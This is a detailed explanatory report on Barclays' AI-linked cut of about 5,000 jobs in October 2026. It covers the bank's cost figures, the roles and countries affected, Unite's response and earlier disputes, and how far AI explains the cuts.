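# How unions, politicians and regulators responded to Barclays' AI-linked job cuts of October 2026

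## What Barclays announced on 22 October 2026

Barclays, a British bank based in London, serves households and businesses in the UK, runs an international investment bank and issues credit cards in the United States. On 22 October 2026, alongside its third-quarter results, it said that it would cut about 5,000 jobs, roughly 5% of its workforce, by the end of the year while it expanded its use of artificial intelligence. Unite, the union that negotiates for Barclays staff in the UK, accused the bank the same day of using AI as an excuse. The options open to unions, ministers and regulators depended on how many posts would go, how soon, where, and for what stated reason.

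Two executives spoke for the bank. CS Venkatakrishnan, group chief executive since November 2021, had previously run its global markets business and been its chief risk officer, according to Barclays. Anna Cross, group finance director since April 2022, gave investors most of the figures. Sharon Graham, general secretary of the union Unite, opposed the bank.

### The job numbers

Barclays counted the reduction in full-time equivalents (FTE), where two half-time posts count as one job, so more than 5,000 people could be affected. FTE can fall through dismissals, voluntary departures or unfilled vacancies, and a single total does not separate them.

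Norman (2026) reported in *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings* that about 1,000 of the jobs went in the first half of 2026 and that the bank planned to remove the remaining 4,000 or so in the third and fourth quarters. The third quarter had ended on 30 September, three weeks before the announcement, so some of the 4,000 posts may already have gone by then. The bank had ten weeks left in the year to remove the rest.

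The 5% figure is rounded. Barclays had about 93,000 employees worldwide at the end of 2025, according to *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, and 5,000 is 5.4% of that. Fortune (2024) reported that Barclays had also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, before most large companies were using the current wave of AI tools in their operations.

In its quarterly report, Barclays cited "organisational simplification and technology change efficiency driven by AI", according to ABC News' *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. It is unclear from this wording how much of the reduction the bank attributes to AI. Barclays linked about 60% of its measures to support functions, which serve the rest of the bank and include technology, operations, finance, legal and compliance.

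### A profitable quarter that missed forecasts

Barclays made a pre-tax profit of £2.3bn in the three months to the end of September, 12% more than a year earlier. City analysts had expected £2.4bn (Ingham, 2026, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI*). The shortfall came mainly from the investment bank, whose income was £3.1bn against a forecast of £3.3bn. Its income from trading shares rose 47% to £1bn, but income from bonds, currencies and commodities fell 19% to about £1bn, when analysts had expected almost £1.3bn.

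Profit attributable to shareholders rose 13% to £1.65bn, trend.at's *Barclays Gewinn im dritten Quartal gestiegen* (2026) reported. The bank also announced that it would return money to investors by buying back a further £500m of its own shares. Its share price nevertheless fell, dpa-AFX's *Barclays streicht nach Gewinnplus 5.000 Jobs* (2026) reported.

Barclays was easy to criticise for announcing job cuts alongside higher profit and a buyback, especially as the results came six days before a Budget in which, Ingham wrote, observers expected the chancellor, John Healey, to raise taxes on banks. Barclays had prepared investors for the cuts in July, when its profits were running well ahead of forecasts, so they were not a response to one disappointing quarter.

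### The cost plan and the July warning

The announcement followed a series of cost-cutting programmes. In February 2024 Barclays set out to remove £2bn of costs by the end of 2026. It had saved £1.7bn by the end of 2025, including £700m that year, according to its *BCS Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

In February 2026 Venkatakrishnan presented a plan for the next three years. Its main target is return on tangible equity, which is profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital, excluding intangible assets such as goodwill. Barclays aims for more than 12% in 2026 and more than 14% in 2028. It also aims to save more than £2bn through efficiencies between 2026 and 2028. Venkatakrishnan plans to do this by standardising the bank's technology and aligning its systems and processes, so that fewer people and fewer separate systems can handle the same business. On a February call for bond investors, Barclays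 still forecast "modest cost growth", with savings absorbing part of the increase.

Costs had become a concern by the half-year results on 28 July. Second-quarter profit rose by more than 30% to £3.3bn, but costs also rose, by about £300m from a year earlier. About £200m of that increase was extra money set aside for pay in the investment bank. Profit beat expectations, but the higher costs held back the shares, according to AJ Bell's *Barclays quarterly profit beats hopes but higher costs peg back shares*.

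On the results call, Goldman Sachs analyst Chris Hallam asked whether analysts' average forecast of £18.2bn for Barclays' spending in 2027 was too high or too low. Cross declined to set an absolute target and pointed instead to the cost-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes on costs, which she expected to fall from the high 50s in 2026 to the low 50s in 2028 (Barclays, 2026). Such a target allows spending to grow as long as income grows faster, but it reassures investors less when income disappoints, as it did in the following quarter.

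The same call contained the first sign of the job cuts. Barclays uses the term "structural cost actions" for one-off restructuring spending meant to lower its later costs. According to Barclays' *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), this spending was about £300m in each of 2024 and 2025, and about £100m in the first half of 2026. Cross expected it to reach up to £500m in the second half, which the bank would fund from its strong first-half profits. She gave no number of jobs when she presented the plan. Two days before the October results, Norman wrote in *Barclays set for investment bank boost as overhaul in focus* (2026) that Venkatakrishnan would come under pressure to show progress.

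The October figures closely match the July guidance. Barclays spent £201m on restructuring in the third quarter and planned to spend about £300m more in the fourth, according to EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026). With the £100m from the first half, the total for 2026 comes to about £600m. That is twice what the bank spent in each of the two previous years, and about twice what it would have spent in 2026 without the extra measures. The July guidance had already indicated this doubling, so the new information on 22 October was the number of jobs affected.

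Barclays also gave investors the absolute cost figures that Cross had held back in July: about £18.5bn for 2026 and £18.4bn for 2027. The 2027 figure is £200m higher than the forecast Hallam had cited.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | £17.7bn | about £18.5bn (forecast) | about £18.4bn (forecast) |
| Restructuring spending | about £300m | about £600m (forecast) | – |
| Gross efficiency savings | £700m | £350m in the first half | more than £1.1bn (forecast) |

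### What the £1.1bn includes

Along with the job cuts, Cross told investors that Barclays expected more than £1.1bn of gross efficiency savings in 2027, meaning savings before new spending and inflation are counted. Barclays expects its total costs to fall by only about £100m between 2026 and 2027, because pay rises, higher prices, investment and other new costs will offset the remaining £1bn or so. On these forecasts, the bank will still spend more in 2027 than it did in 2025.

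The £1.1bn is too much to be the cost of employing 5,000 people at Barclays' average, even with pensions, bonuses and employer's taxes included. It comes to £220,000 a job. Barclays' total costs in 2025 were £17.7bn, or about £190,000 for each of its 93,000 employees, and that includes computers, buildings, marketing and everything else the bank pays for. The average cost of employing someone there must therefore be well below £190,000.

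Even at £190,000 a post, cutting 5,000 jobs would save £950m and leave a gap of £150m. The true gap is probably much wider. If, for illustration, a post costs £100,000 a year, the cuts would save £500m, less than half the total. Job cuts alone would close the gap only if the posts removed cost far more than Barclays' average, which is unlikely because most of the measures fall on support functions rather than traders and dealmakers.

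Cross's July guidance is consistent with this. She expected restructuring spending to save roughly as much as it cost within twelve months, so the £600m spent in 2026 should produce annual savings of about £600m, though some may come from measures other than job cuts. The other £500m or so would have to come from the bank's continuing efficiency work. Cross described two such projects in July. Barclays had merged the finance and personnel systems of Tesco Bank, which it bought in 2024, into its own, and it was moving its UK corporate clients from five online platforms to one.

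The £1.1bn is therefore a poor measure of what the departing staff cost, and using it that way overstates the bank's gain from the redundancies. It does show how far the bank has brought its plan forward. If savings in the second half of 2026 match the £350m of the first, Barclays will have saved about £1.8bn by the end of 2027, with a year left to reach its three-year target of more than £2bn.

### The promise on skills

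Graham complained that Barclays should have retrained its staff instead of discarding them. When Newsweek put the criticism to Barclays, the bank replied that it was already investing in its workforce and cited £150m for "our colleagues' future skills by 2030" (Cameron, 2026, *AI is coming for bankers*). Barclays presented the £150m as an example of existing investment, so it does not appear to be a concession to the union or a fund for the people losing their jobs.

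The sum is small compared with the others in the announcement. It comes to about £1,700 for each of the roughly 88,000 employees who would remain, for the whole period to 2030. Barclays expected to spend four times the total on restructuring in 2026 alone.

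## Which roles and countries the cuts were reported to affect

Most of what outsiders know about the jobs being cut comes from a few sentences by Anna Cross, Barclays' finance director, which news outlets paraphrased differently. The location of the jobs is even less certain. Cameron reported that Barclays told Newsweek the cuts would be worldwide, but the bank published no breakdown by country.

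### Support functions and the 60% figure

Cross told reporters on 22 October that "around 60% of the group actions relate to support functions, including fewer developers", according to the Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026). Several outlets reported this as a share of jobs rather than of "actions". Human Resources Director's *Barclays cuts 5,000 jobs as it leans on AI to lower costs* (2026) put support functions at 60% of the roles affected. A Reuters story in Business Standard, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026), put them at 60% of the job cuts. EconoTimes kept Cross's wording, as did Mawson's *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (2026).

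The wording matters because Cross may have been referring to the bank's "structural cost actions", its restructuring spending. In that case, 60% of the money, or about £360m of the £600m expected for 2026, would go on support functions. Their share of the job cuts could be quite different, because some posts cost more to remove than others. If all the money went on removing posts, and a support post cost half as much to remove as any other, support functions would account for 75% of the posts cut, or 3,750. If a support post cost twice as much, on the same assumption, the share would be about 43%, or some 2,100 posts.

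The percentage is still more likely to be a share of jobs, because Cross gave it straight after the total of 5,000. In that case, support functions would lose about 3,000 jobs and the rest of the bank about 2,000. Developers would make up only some of the 3,000, and Cross gave no separate number for them.

Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, told Cameron that the range of jobs was one of the interesting things about the announcement. He said earlier discussion of AI and employment had mostly concerned routine, administrative and entry-level work, whereas software development and analysis are specialist jobs.

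Like Barclays, Standard Chartered is concentrating its cuts on such posts. In May, it announced plans to remove more than 7,000 corporate-function jobs by 2030, Mawson reported. HSBC's reported plans affect more customer-facing work. It intends to cut the number of financial advisers in its UK wealth business by 70%, according to a Bloomberg report that Cameron cited.

### Call centres, branches and the investment bank

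Mawson reported that Cross also said better customer-facing technology had reduced the number of calls to Barclays' call centres by 10% over the past year, and that other technology had made call centre staff more productive. Both changes reduce the number of people the bank needs to answer the phone, but Cross did not say how many call centre jobs had gone or would go.

The number of employees per branch fell by about 10% over the same period, a figure closer to a headcount. The change in total branch staff also depends on the number of branches, and Barclays told investors in July that it was expanding its branch network. If it had 3% more branches, for example, total branch staff would fall by only about 7%. Part of the fall must also have come before 2026, and those posts would not count towards this year's 5,000.

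Kumar (2026) reported in *Barclays to Cut 5,000 Jobs, India May Be Hit* that the cuts also affect the investment bank, but gave no figure for it. Venkatakrishnan said he was disappointed with trading in bonds and similar products and promised to give it his attention. Reuters, in the Business Standard story, did not link any of the job cuts to that remark, though the investment bank's weak quarter makes cuts among traders seem plausible.

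### Barclays UK is a division, not a country

According to Cameron, executives said on the results call that the changes would most affect the bank's "United Kingdom arm", but Kumar expected much of the impact to fall on India. The accounts are compatible because some of the people who do the work of Barclays UK, the division serving British retail and small-business customers, are in other countries.

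If Barclays cut a team in India that processed applications from British customers, the Barclays UK division would lose the jobs, but the redundancies would be in India. Conversely, a lawyer in London who works only for the investment bank is employed in the United Kingdom but not in the Barclays UK division. A statement about the division is therefore a poor guide to the number of redundancies in Britain.

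The cuts to branch staff fall mainly or entirely on Britain, where Barclays has its retail branches. Barclays said in July that its US consumer bank has more than 25 million customers and no branches. Software development is harder to place because it can be done in any country where the bank has an office.

The 2023 job cuts show that the divisions affected can be a poor guide to the countries affected. Barclays cut about 5,000 jobs that year too, from a workforce then reported as 84,000. Most of the people affected worked in Barclays Execution Services, the group's support arm, or on the operating side of Barclays UK, a spokesperson said in City AM's *Barclays cut 5,000 jobs in 2023 in bid to ‘simplify and reshape’*. Yet only about a quarter of the cuts were in the United Kingdom, according to the BBC's *Barclays bank cut 5,000 jobs in cost-saving drive*, which leaves about 3,750 abroad.

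### How firm the India report is

The prediction about India comes from an article that Gulte, an Indian film and politics news site, published on the afternoon of the announcement. Kumar wrote that "a significant share of the impact could fall on India-based operations", where staff handle some of the back-office work for the UK business. He cited no executive, document or other news report for the prediction.

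Kumar may have inferred it because the programme centres on Barclays UK and India does some of that division's work. The inference is reasonable, and the 2023 cuts lend it some support because most of them fell outside Britain. But it is not evidence that Barclays has chosen particular teams in India, and Kumar himself wrote "could". The Reuters story that Business Standard carried for Indian readers that night did not mention job losses in India. IANS's *Barclays likely to cut about 5 pc of workforce in AI era* (2026), from an Indian news agency, quoted the results document, in which Barclays described the cuts as "expected technology-enabled FTE reductions", a phrase that does not specify a location.

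India may also gain work from Barclays. People Matters, an Indian workplace news site, cited a Telegraph report on a separate plan to move advertising and content jobs from London. The plan put up to 50 London jobs at risk and included closing a content-writing team of about 20 at the bank's Canary Wharf headquarters. Barclays expected to replace them with a larger team in India, supported by AI tools.

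The numbers are small, but such a move complicates any count by country, because London loses posts, India gains at least as many, and the group's total does not fall. If the 5,000 is a net reduction across the whole bank, it excludes these moves, and British staff could lose more jobs than Britain's share of the 5,000 suggests. India's gains could also hide losses among its existing staff.

### Glasgow

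Barclays has a major campus in Glasgow. The Scottish technology news site DIGIT reported in *Barclays to Cut 5,000 Jobs Amid AI Expansion* (2026) that the effect on the bank's Scottish workforce was unclear because Barclays gave no regional breakdown. DIGIT cited no redundancy notice at the campus and no estimate of job losses there.

The Glasgow campus's exposure depends on what its staff do. Teams in software, operations or finance would belong to the support functions that Cross singled out, whichever division they serve. Staff in Scottish branches face a different risk, from the reduction in employees per branch. No one can quantify either risk without figures from Barclays, so the lack of a reported total for Glasgow does not suggest that the campus will avoid cuts.

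### What different splits would mean for Britain

The number of British posts that could be cut depends heavily on the assumptions used. The table below treats the 60% as a share of jobs, which gives 3,000 support posts and 2,000 others. The first row applies the 2023 proportion, and the other two are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Assumption | Posts lost in the UK | Posts lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
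| A quarter of all cuts are in the UK, as in 2023 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| All the other posts are in the UK and all the support posts are abroad | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| All the other posts and half the support posts are in the UK | 3,500 | 1,500 |

The 2023 proportion may be too low for 2026. If branches and British call centres account for most of the 2,000 posts outside support functions, the UK total would pass 1,250 even if no British support jobs were cut. But some of the 2,000 could come from the investment bank and the US card business, and those posts might be abroad.

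Firmer numbers may take months to appear. In November 2023, Unite put the British losses at 900 jobs, mostly in compliance, finance, legal, policy, IT and risk. Barclays would not confirm that figure at the time, according to Eastern Eye's *Barclays to cut 900 jobs in the UK*. The bank confirmed the worldwide total of 5,000 only the following year. In 2026 it has given the total in advance, but Norman's *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze* (2026) still described the cuts on 3 November as about 5% of the global workforce.

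Barclays' headcount at the end of 2026 will not by itself show how many posts the bank cut, because acquisitions can add staff even as it cuts jobs elsewhere. Barclays completed its purchase of Best Egg, a US consumer lender, in the second quarter and expected to complete its purchase of GoHenry, a children's money app, later in the year. NatWest, a British rival, made its figures easier to interpret. According to Norman, it reported 1,400 fewer staff so far in 2026, excluding employees of a newly acquired wealth manager, and linked about a quarter of the cuts to the sale of a consultancy business. To be comparable, Barclays' figures would need to separate the posts it eliminated from changes caused by acquisitions and transfers between countries.

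| Area | Confirmed by Barclays | Reported or inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support functions | About 60% of "actions", including fewer developers | About 3,000 posts, if the 60% is a share of jobs | Number of developers |
| Call centres | Volumes down 10% in a year | Fewer staff needed | Number of posts |
| Branches | Staff per branch down about 10% in a year | Losses mainly or entirely in Britain | How many posts count towards the 5,000 |
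| Investment bank | – | Also affected (Kumar) | Number and type of posts |
| United Kingdom | Included in a worldwide programme | Barclays UK, the division, most affected (Cameron) | Number of posts in the country |
| India | – | Could bear a significant share (Kumar, no source given) | Losses, and any gains from transferred work |
| Glasgow | – | Impact unclear (DIGIT) | Whether any posts will go |

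## How Unite responded, and what it had won from Barclays before

Sharon Graham of Unite responded on the day Barclays announced the cuts. She said the bank was using AI as an excuse and taking a short-term approach, and that it should retrain its staff. She also said Unite accepts new technology, but not at the expense of skilled jobs. Her full statement does not appear to be on Unite's website, so press quotations are the best public record of it.

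### Graham's claims

Graham said Barclays was using AI "as an excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering workforce", according to DIGIT. She may have meant that the bank gave a false reason for cuts that have little to do with AI, or that AI does let fewer people do the work but Barclays chose to dismiss staff it could have moved to other jobs. Her call for retraining suggests that she accepts at least some of what the bank says about AI, since retraining staff would have little point if AI were not changing their work.

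Graham wanted employers to improve their employees' skills "so that they remain employed as new technology changes the workplace", Cameron reported. If Barclays sticks to its total of 5,000 cuts, retraining cannot save the posts, but it can keep the people who hold them employed if they move into posts that other staff have left. If an illustrative 8% of Barclays' 93,000 employees resigned or retired in a year, about 7,400 posts would fall vacant. In principle, the bank could then remove 5,000 posts without dismissing anyone, by moving the people affected into some of those vacancies and hiring less from outside.

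In practice, many of the vacancies would be in the wrong place or need different skills. A software developer in Glasgow cannot easily take over a branch job in Kent, let alone one in another country. Barclays also planned to finish the cuts within ten weeks of announcing them, and few people can learn a new occupation in that time. Serious retraining would have had to start well before October, or the bank would have had to make the cuts more slowly.

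Graham also accused Barclays of "taking a short-term, kneejerk approach". "Kneejerk" is hard to reconcile with the bank's guidance to investors three months earlier, in July. But Barclays gave no number of jobs then, so the scale of the cuts may still have shocked staff. "Short-term" is easier to defend, because Cross expected the restructuring to pay for itself within about twelve months, while the bank plans to spread its £150m of spending on skills over the period to 2030.

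Graham was more conciliatory about technology. She said that Unite recognised the need to adopt new tools, but that the changes must "never come at the expense of good, meaningful, skilled jobs". Taken literally, this rules out cutting any skilled job, including those of the developers Cross mentioned. If it is an opening position in negotiations, Unite could still accept a deal in which Barclays uses AI as it likes and finds other work for the staff it no longer needs.

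Graham said that Unite was working with its members to "reset this destructive announcement", but did not explain what a reset would involve. In her remarks quoted in the news, she did not threaten a strike or ask for a guarantee against compulsory redundancies (dismissals rather than voluntary departures). Unite may have asked for such a guarantee privately, since it had done so publicly in both of the 2023 rounds.

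### The talks and the bank's reply

Unite also said it was in urgent and frank talks with Barclays, according to 凤凰网's *巴克莱宣布裁员5000人，英国工会斥其以AI为借口抛弃员工* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service. The phrase "urgent and frank" is translated from Chinese, so Unite's original wording may have been slightly different. The report did not identify who was taking part in the talks or what Unite had asked for.

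Barclays' public response to Graham was general. A spokesperson cited the £150m for skills and told Cameron that the bank was "building the workforce and skills needed to deliver our strategy". Both replies concern the workforce that Barclays wants in future, and neither includes a commitment to departing staff, such as looking for other posts for them or seeking volunteers before dismissing anyone.

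There appear to be no public reports from November or early December of a further meeting, a ballot of members or an agreement on redeployment or compulsory redundancies. This does not mean the talks failed, since employers and unions often negotiate redundancy terms in private. Barclays may also be handling the cuts department by department, which would attract less coverage than a single national agreement.

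Unite also seems to be the only union that responded to these cuts. DIGIT's article refers to criticism from "unions" in its introduction, but Unite is the only one it names. No union or staff body in India appears to have commented, even though Kumar's article suggested India could bear a significant share of the losses. Without a breakdown of the cuts by country, an Indian organisation would have had little to respond to.

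### Whom Unite represents

Unite (2026) said in June that it represented about 35,000 of the bank's UK staff in its branches, corporate departments and operations. The figure counts all staff for whom Barclays has agreed to bargain with Unite (known as recognition), whether or not they are members. The number who pay subscriptions and can vote in Unite's ballots could be much lower.

Barclays has about 45,000 employees in the UK, according to People Matters' *Barclays mandates three office days a week for staff*, so Unite's figure covers more than three-quarters of them but only 38% of the bank's employees worldwide. If the UK took a quarter of the cuts, as in 2023, Unite would have no formal role in the other three-quarters, and winning everything it asked for in Britain could still leave most of the people affected no better off.

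Unite represents branch staff as well as the corporate and operational staff who make up much of the support functions, where Barclays is concentrating its cuts. When Barclays removed about 1,700 branch roles in an earlier round, including cashiers, personal bankers and branch managers, Unite called the decision a "colossal mistake" and warned that customer service could suffer.

### The June pay deal

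Unite's most recent success at Barclays was over pay. On 3 June 2026 it announced that members had voted to accept an offer worth 4.6%, with 5.35% for around 20,000 lower-paid employees, when Retail Prices Index inflation was 3%. For someone earning £30,000, a 5.35% rise is worth about £1,600 a year, while £900 would have kept up with prices.

Graham said Barclays had improved its offer after members made clear the original was "not good enough". Unite did not say what the original offer was, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It called the vote overwhelming but gave no turnout or count, which would have suggested roughly how many active members it has.

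The deal shows that Barclays negotiates with Unite and sometimes makes concessions, but it is weaker evidence of what the union can achieve over job cuts. Barclays needs the union to accept a pay settlement, whereas the law on large redundancies requires the bank only to consult it. A pay rise also costs the bank a known sum, while the 2026 cuts are part of a savings plan it has already presented to shareholders.

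### The dispute over office attendance

By September relations had worsened. Barclays had told staff that from October most would have to work in the office at least three days a week, and managing directors four. People Matters, citing The Banker, reported that the change was likely to affect about half of the UK workforce, some 22,500 people. Unite said it had received "significant feedback" from employees and had raised their concerns with the bank. It wanted Barclays to base any change on evidence, including evidence of how the change would affect wellbeing and productivity.

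More than 1,000 employees signed a union-backed letter opposing the rule, as Randall (2026) reported in *Barclays faces staff revolt over tightened return-to-office rules*. A thousand is between 4% and 5% of the people likely to be affected. Support may have been wider, because some staff will have been reluctant to sign a complaint about their employer.

The union wanted exemptions for people with long commutes and a one-off payment towards higher costs, according to *Kontorskrav väcker ilska på Barclays* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article that drew on the Financial Times. *Barclays staffers are demanding more money to return to the office* (Burleigh, 2026) also lists childcare vouchers and travel allowances, and puts the cost of childcare and commuting at $410 a week, or about £305. For anyone facing that cost, a £1,600 pay rise would cover just over five weeks.

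Barclays said attendance requirements varied by business area and that it still valued flexibility. It described the change as bringing the remaining staff into line with the rest of the bank. HSBC and Santander had also tightened their rules, which made it harder for Unite to present Barclays as an exception.

The job cuts came in the month the rule took effect and affected some of the same staff. Operations and technology teams, both part of the support functions, were among those likely to have to come in more often. The rule may also help Barclays meet its job-cut target. If people resign because they cannot manage the extra travel and the bank does not replace them, its FTE count falls without redundancies. There is no evidence that Barclays tightened the rule for this purpose, but voluntary departures would make the cuts cheaper.

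It is hard to tell whether the overlap strengthened Unite. The union already had an active campaign and a list of staff willing to sign a letter, but people who fear for their jobs may be less willing to argue with their employer about where they work.

### September 2023: about 450 jobs

The best evidence of what Unite can achieve over redundancies comes from 2023, when it publicised two rounds of cuts within three months.

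On 12 September 2023 Unite announced that Barclays was cutting more than 450 jobs, according to Sharecast News' *Barclays to cut more than 450 jobs, says Unite* (2023). City AM's *Barclays* reported, citing the PA news agency, that the cuts were likely to fall on mid- to senior-level head office staff. Unite described the same people as earning moderate salaries. The union had an obvious reason to prefer that description, but both may be accurate, since a middle manager in a bank's head office can earn far less than its traders.

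Unite called the decision "unnecessary and unjustified" and planned to press the chief executive to guarantee no compulsory job losses. Its national officer, Dominic Hook, asked how a profitable company could cut so many staff during a cost-of-living crisis. The union told Barclays to "scrap these plans and reconsider" and offered to help arrange retraining and redeployment, according to GB News' *Barclays bank to lay off over 450 staff*.

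Barclays attributed the changes to how customers were choosing to deal with it, which explains branch closures better than head office cuts. It also said it was supporting the affected staff and "working closely with Unite". There is no sign that Unite got the guarantee it wanted, and eleven weeks later it was again asking Barclays to avoid compulsory redundancies.

### November 2023: 900 jobs

Unite said Barclays told UK staff at lunchtime on Tuesday 28 November about the next round of job cuts, which the union put at 900. The Irish News (2023) reported that Unite called the timing "disgraceful" so close to Christmas. The union also objected because the cuts would affect families already facing higher food and fuel prices, and because the bank was wealthy.

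The last of these took up most of Graham's statement. She accused Barclays of "cutting jobs to further boost its massive profits". Unite pointed out that the bank had made £6.4bn in the first nine months of 2023 and paid £2.7bn to shareholders over two years, according to FStech's *Around 900 Barclays UK jobs at risk claims Unite*. The union asked Barclays to avoid all compulsory redundancies and to redeploy staff within the affected parts of the business.

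Barclays replied that it was simplifying the business, removing layers of management and improving its "technology and automation capabilities". It had also been open about wanting higher returns, so Unite's attack on profits addressed a motive the bank acknowledged. In October 2023 Venkatakrishnan spoke of "further opportunities to enhance returns for shareholders" through cost efficiencies, The Financial Gazette reported.

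This time Unite secured better payments and support for the people losing their jobs, including those with less than two years' service, according to The London Weekly. UK law gives employees a right to a redundancy payment only after two years with an employer, so without an agreement, more recent hires might have left with little more than their notice pay. It is unclear how much better the payments were, and a second outlet or a published agreement would make the claim stronger.

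The improved terms did not reduce the number of redundancies, and there is little evidence that anything else Unite did reduced it. If all the September posts were in Britain, the two rounds total about 1,350 jobs. HRreview's *Barclays slashes 5,000 jobs* puts the UK's share of that year's cuts at roughly a quarter, or 1,250 jobs. The similar totals suggest that most of the cuts Unite publicised went ahead, though the comparison is inexact because "a quarter" is rounded and some of the November posts may have gone in 2024.

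Barclays cut some of those jobs without redundancies, by freezing hiring in mid-2023 and leaving vacancies unfilled, City AM reported, citing Sky News. This spared some employees from dismissal, which was part of what Unite wanted. But the freeze began before the September announcement, so Unite's campaign against those cuts cannot have caused it.

### What changed in 2026

| | September 2023 | November 2023 | October 2026 |
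|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | About 450 | 900 in the UK | About 5,000 worldwide; UK number unknown |
| Roles | Mid- to senior-level head office staff | Mostly compliance, finance, legal, policy, IT and risk | Support functions, including developers; also branches |
| Bank's explanation | Changing customer habits | Simplification, fewer managers, automation | Simplification, AI |
| Unite's public demands | Scrap the plans; no compulsory job losses; retraining and redeployment | No compulsory redundancies; redeployment | Retraining; a "reset" |
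| Reported gains for staff | None | Better payments and support, including for newer staff | None by early December |

In 2026, Barclays is again cutting office staff towards the end of a profitable year, and Unite is again asking it to keep people by retraining them. The bank had already cited automation in November 2023, but in 2026 it also claimed that AI had made developers more productive and that it therefore needed fewer of them.

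Graham changed her argument accordingly. In 2023 she argued that a bank making so much money had no need to cut jobs. In the remarks quoted in 2026 she argued that AI did not justify the cuts, and she did not mention profits, although Barclays had just announced higher profit and a share buyback. The newer argument may appeal to more people, because people in many occupations worry about AI. But it is harder to prove, because only the bank knows which posts AI has made unnecessary, whereas anyone could check its profits in its accounts.

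Unite also had less public information to use than in 2023, when it could attack a specific number of British job losses. In 2026 it was responding to a worldwide total of 5,000 posts, and neither Barclays nor Unite has said how many of those belong to staff the union represents. If Barclays gives Unite that number during consultation, the union may again be the first to publish it.

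## Whether AI caused the cuts or served as an excuse

Graham's charge that Barclays used AI as an excuse is hard to test, because people mean different things by saying AI caused a job cut. AI tools may already do the departing staff's work, or the bank may be cutting now because it expects them to do that work later. It may also be making cuts it would have made anyway and citing AI because new technology sounds better than saving money. More than one of these can be true, since a software developer and a branch cashier may lose their jobs for different reasons.

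| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Teams handle the same workload with fewer people after adopting an AI tool | Posts go in teams that have no such tool |
| The bank expects AI to do the work | Posts go before the tools are ready; internal plans count on later gains | Output per person had already risen before the posts went |
| Ordinary cost-cutting presented as AI | The bank made similar cuts before it had the tools | Cuts fall mainly where AI has raised output most |

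Barclays holds most of this evidence and has published little of it. Outsiders have to work from the remarks of two executives, a few operating figures and the bank's earlier job cuts.

### What the executives said

Cross made the clearest claim that AI is already reducing the number of people Barclays needs. She said there would be fewer developers "as AI makes our people more productive". How many posts she meant depends partly on the punctuation, which differs between reports. The Guardian's version, which Bot Mutiny quoted, has a comma between "fewer developers" and the remark about AI, so the remark could cover all the support functions, or about 3,000 posts if the 60% is a share of jobs. Mawson and Cameron printed the quote without the comma, which ties AI to the developers alone.

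According to Bot Mutiny, Venkatakrishnan gave no figure when asked how many of the cuts were directly linked to AI. He said Barclays had made "deep investments" in technology and had simplified its processes, and that this was "driving the bulk of the efficiency gains". The bank does not appear to have given a figure since.

Norman gave AI a much larger role when describing that answer in November, writing that Venkatakrishnan had credited AI itself with most of the gains. The longer quotation is more reliable because it includes the preceding sentence about technology and processes. It also fits Norman's report on the day of the results, in which Venkatakrishnan attributed the job cuts to "the investments which we've made in technology over a number of years".

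Venkatakrishnan's best-known remark, that AI is "the icing on the cake, not the cake", is weaker evidence than it seems that AI played a small part in the cuts, because he was describing the order in which the bank modernises. Barclays first standardises its data, upgrades its systems and simplifies its processes, and only then can AI work well. Chowdhury (2026), in *Indian American banker CS Venkatakrishnan leads Barclays’ AI push*, quoted him as saying "Where the infrastructure is modern, we've been applying it here". A bank could follow that order and still cut many posts because of AI at the end. His answer to the direct question about jobs is better evidence of the size of AI's effect on them.

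He also had reasons to play AI down. He had presented the plan to standardise the bank's technology to investors in February, so crediting that plan meant crediting his own strategy. Bank chiefs can also face a backlash for speaking bluntly about replacing people. Bill Winters, chief executive of Standard Chartered, described his bank's plans as partly a matter of replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment, and later apologised (Short, 2026, *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold*). But Barclays was trying to convince investors that its costs would fall, and a bolder claim for AI might have helped. His caution is somewhat more credible because it did not clearly serve the bank's interest.

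The bank's written statements are no more exact. In its quarterly report, Barclays named AI alongside organisational simplification without ranking them. The results document that IANS quoted used the term "technology-enabled", which could refer to a new payments system as easily as an AI model.

### Developers

A real effect is most likely in software development. Maple, the Warwick professor, told Cameron that software development and analysis were "being increasingly automated". Reuters, in the Business Standard story, called Cross's statement one of the clearest signs yet from a big bank that AI lets firms employ fewer people in such roles. But that judgment relies on Cross's word, because Barclays published no measure of how much its developers produce.

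Even a large productivity gain from AI does not lead directly to job cuts, because managers decide whether to use it to build more software or to employ fewer developers. The number of developers a bank needs is the amount of software work it wants done divided by what each developer can do. If AI raises each developer's output by 10%, the bank needs about 9% fewer developers to do the same work, or the same number to build 10% more software.

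Barclays is also reducing the amount of software it has to maintain, for example by moving corporate clients from five online platforms to one. If that cut the work by 10% and AI raised each developer's output by 10%, the bank would need about 18% fewer developers. Either change alone would reduce the number needed by no more than about 10%. An executive could truthfully mention AI, simplification or both when explaining such a cut, and the number of lost posts attributed to each would depend partly on how the bank chose to count them. This may be one reason Venkatakrishnan gave no number.

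AI's part in the cuts also depends on how many of the lost jobs were developers'. For illustration, if developers held between a third and two-thirds of the 3,000 support posts, Cross's remark would apply to about 1,000 to 2,000 jobs, or a fifth to two-fifths of the 5,000 total. These figures would overstate AI's part if simpler systems had also reduced the need for developers. For AI to account for more than half of the cuts, it would have to account for nearly all the support posts, including those in finance, legal and compliance, or for many posts outside support.

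### Call centres and branches

In Mawson's account, Cross credited "customer-facing technology" for the 10% fall in calls to Barclays' call centres, without naming AI. That could mean a chatbot that answers questions, but it could also mean a clearer app or an online form that lets customers change an address without phoning. Banks were moving customers from the telephone to the app well before generative AI became widely available, so the fall may not be a second case of AI replacing work.

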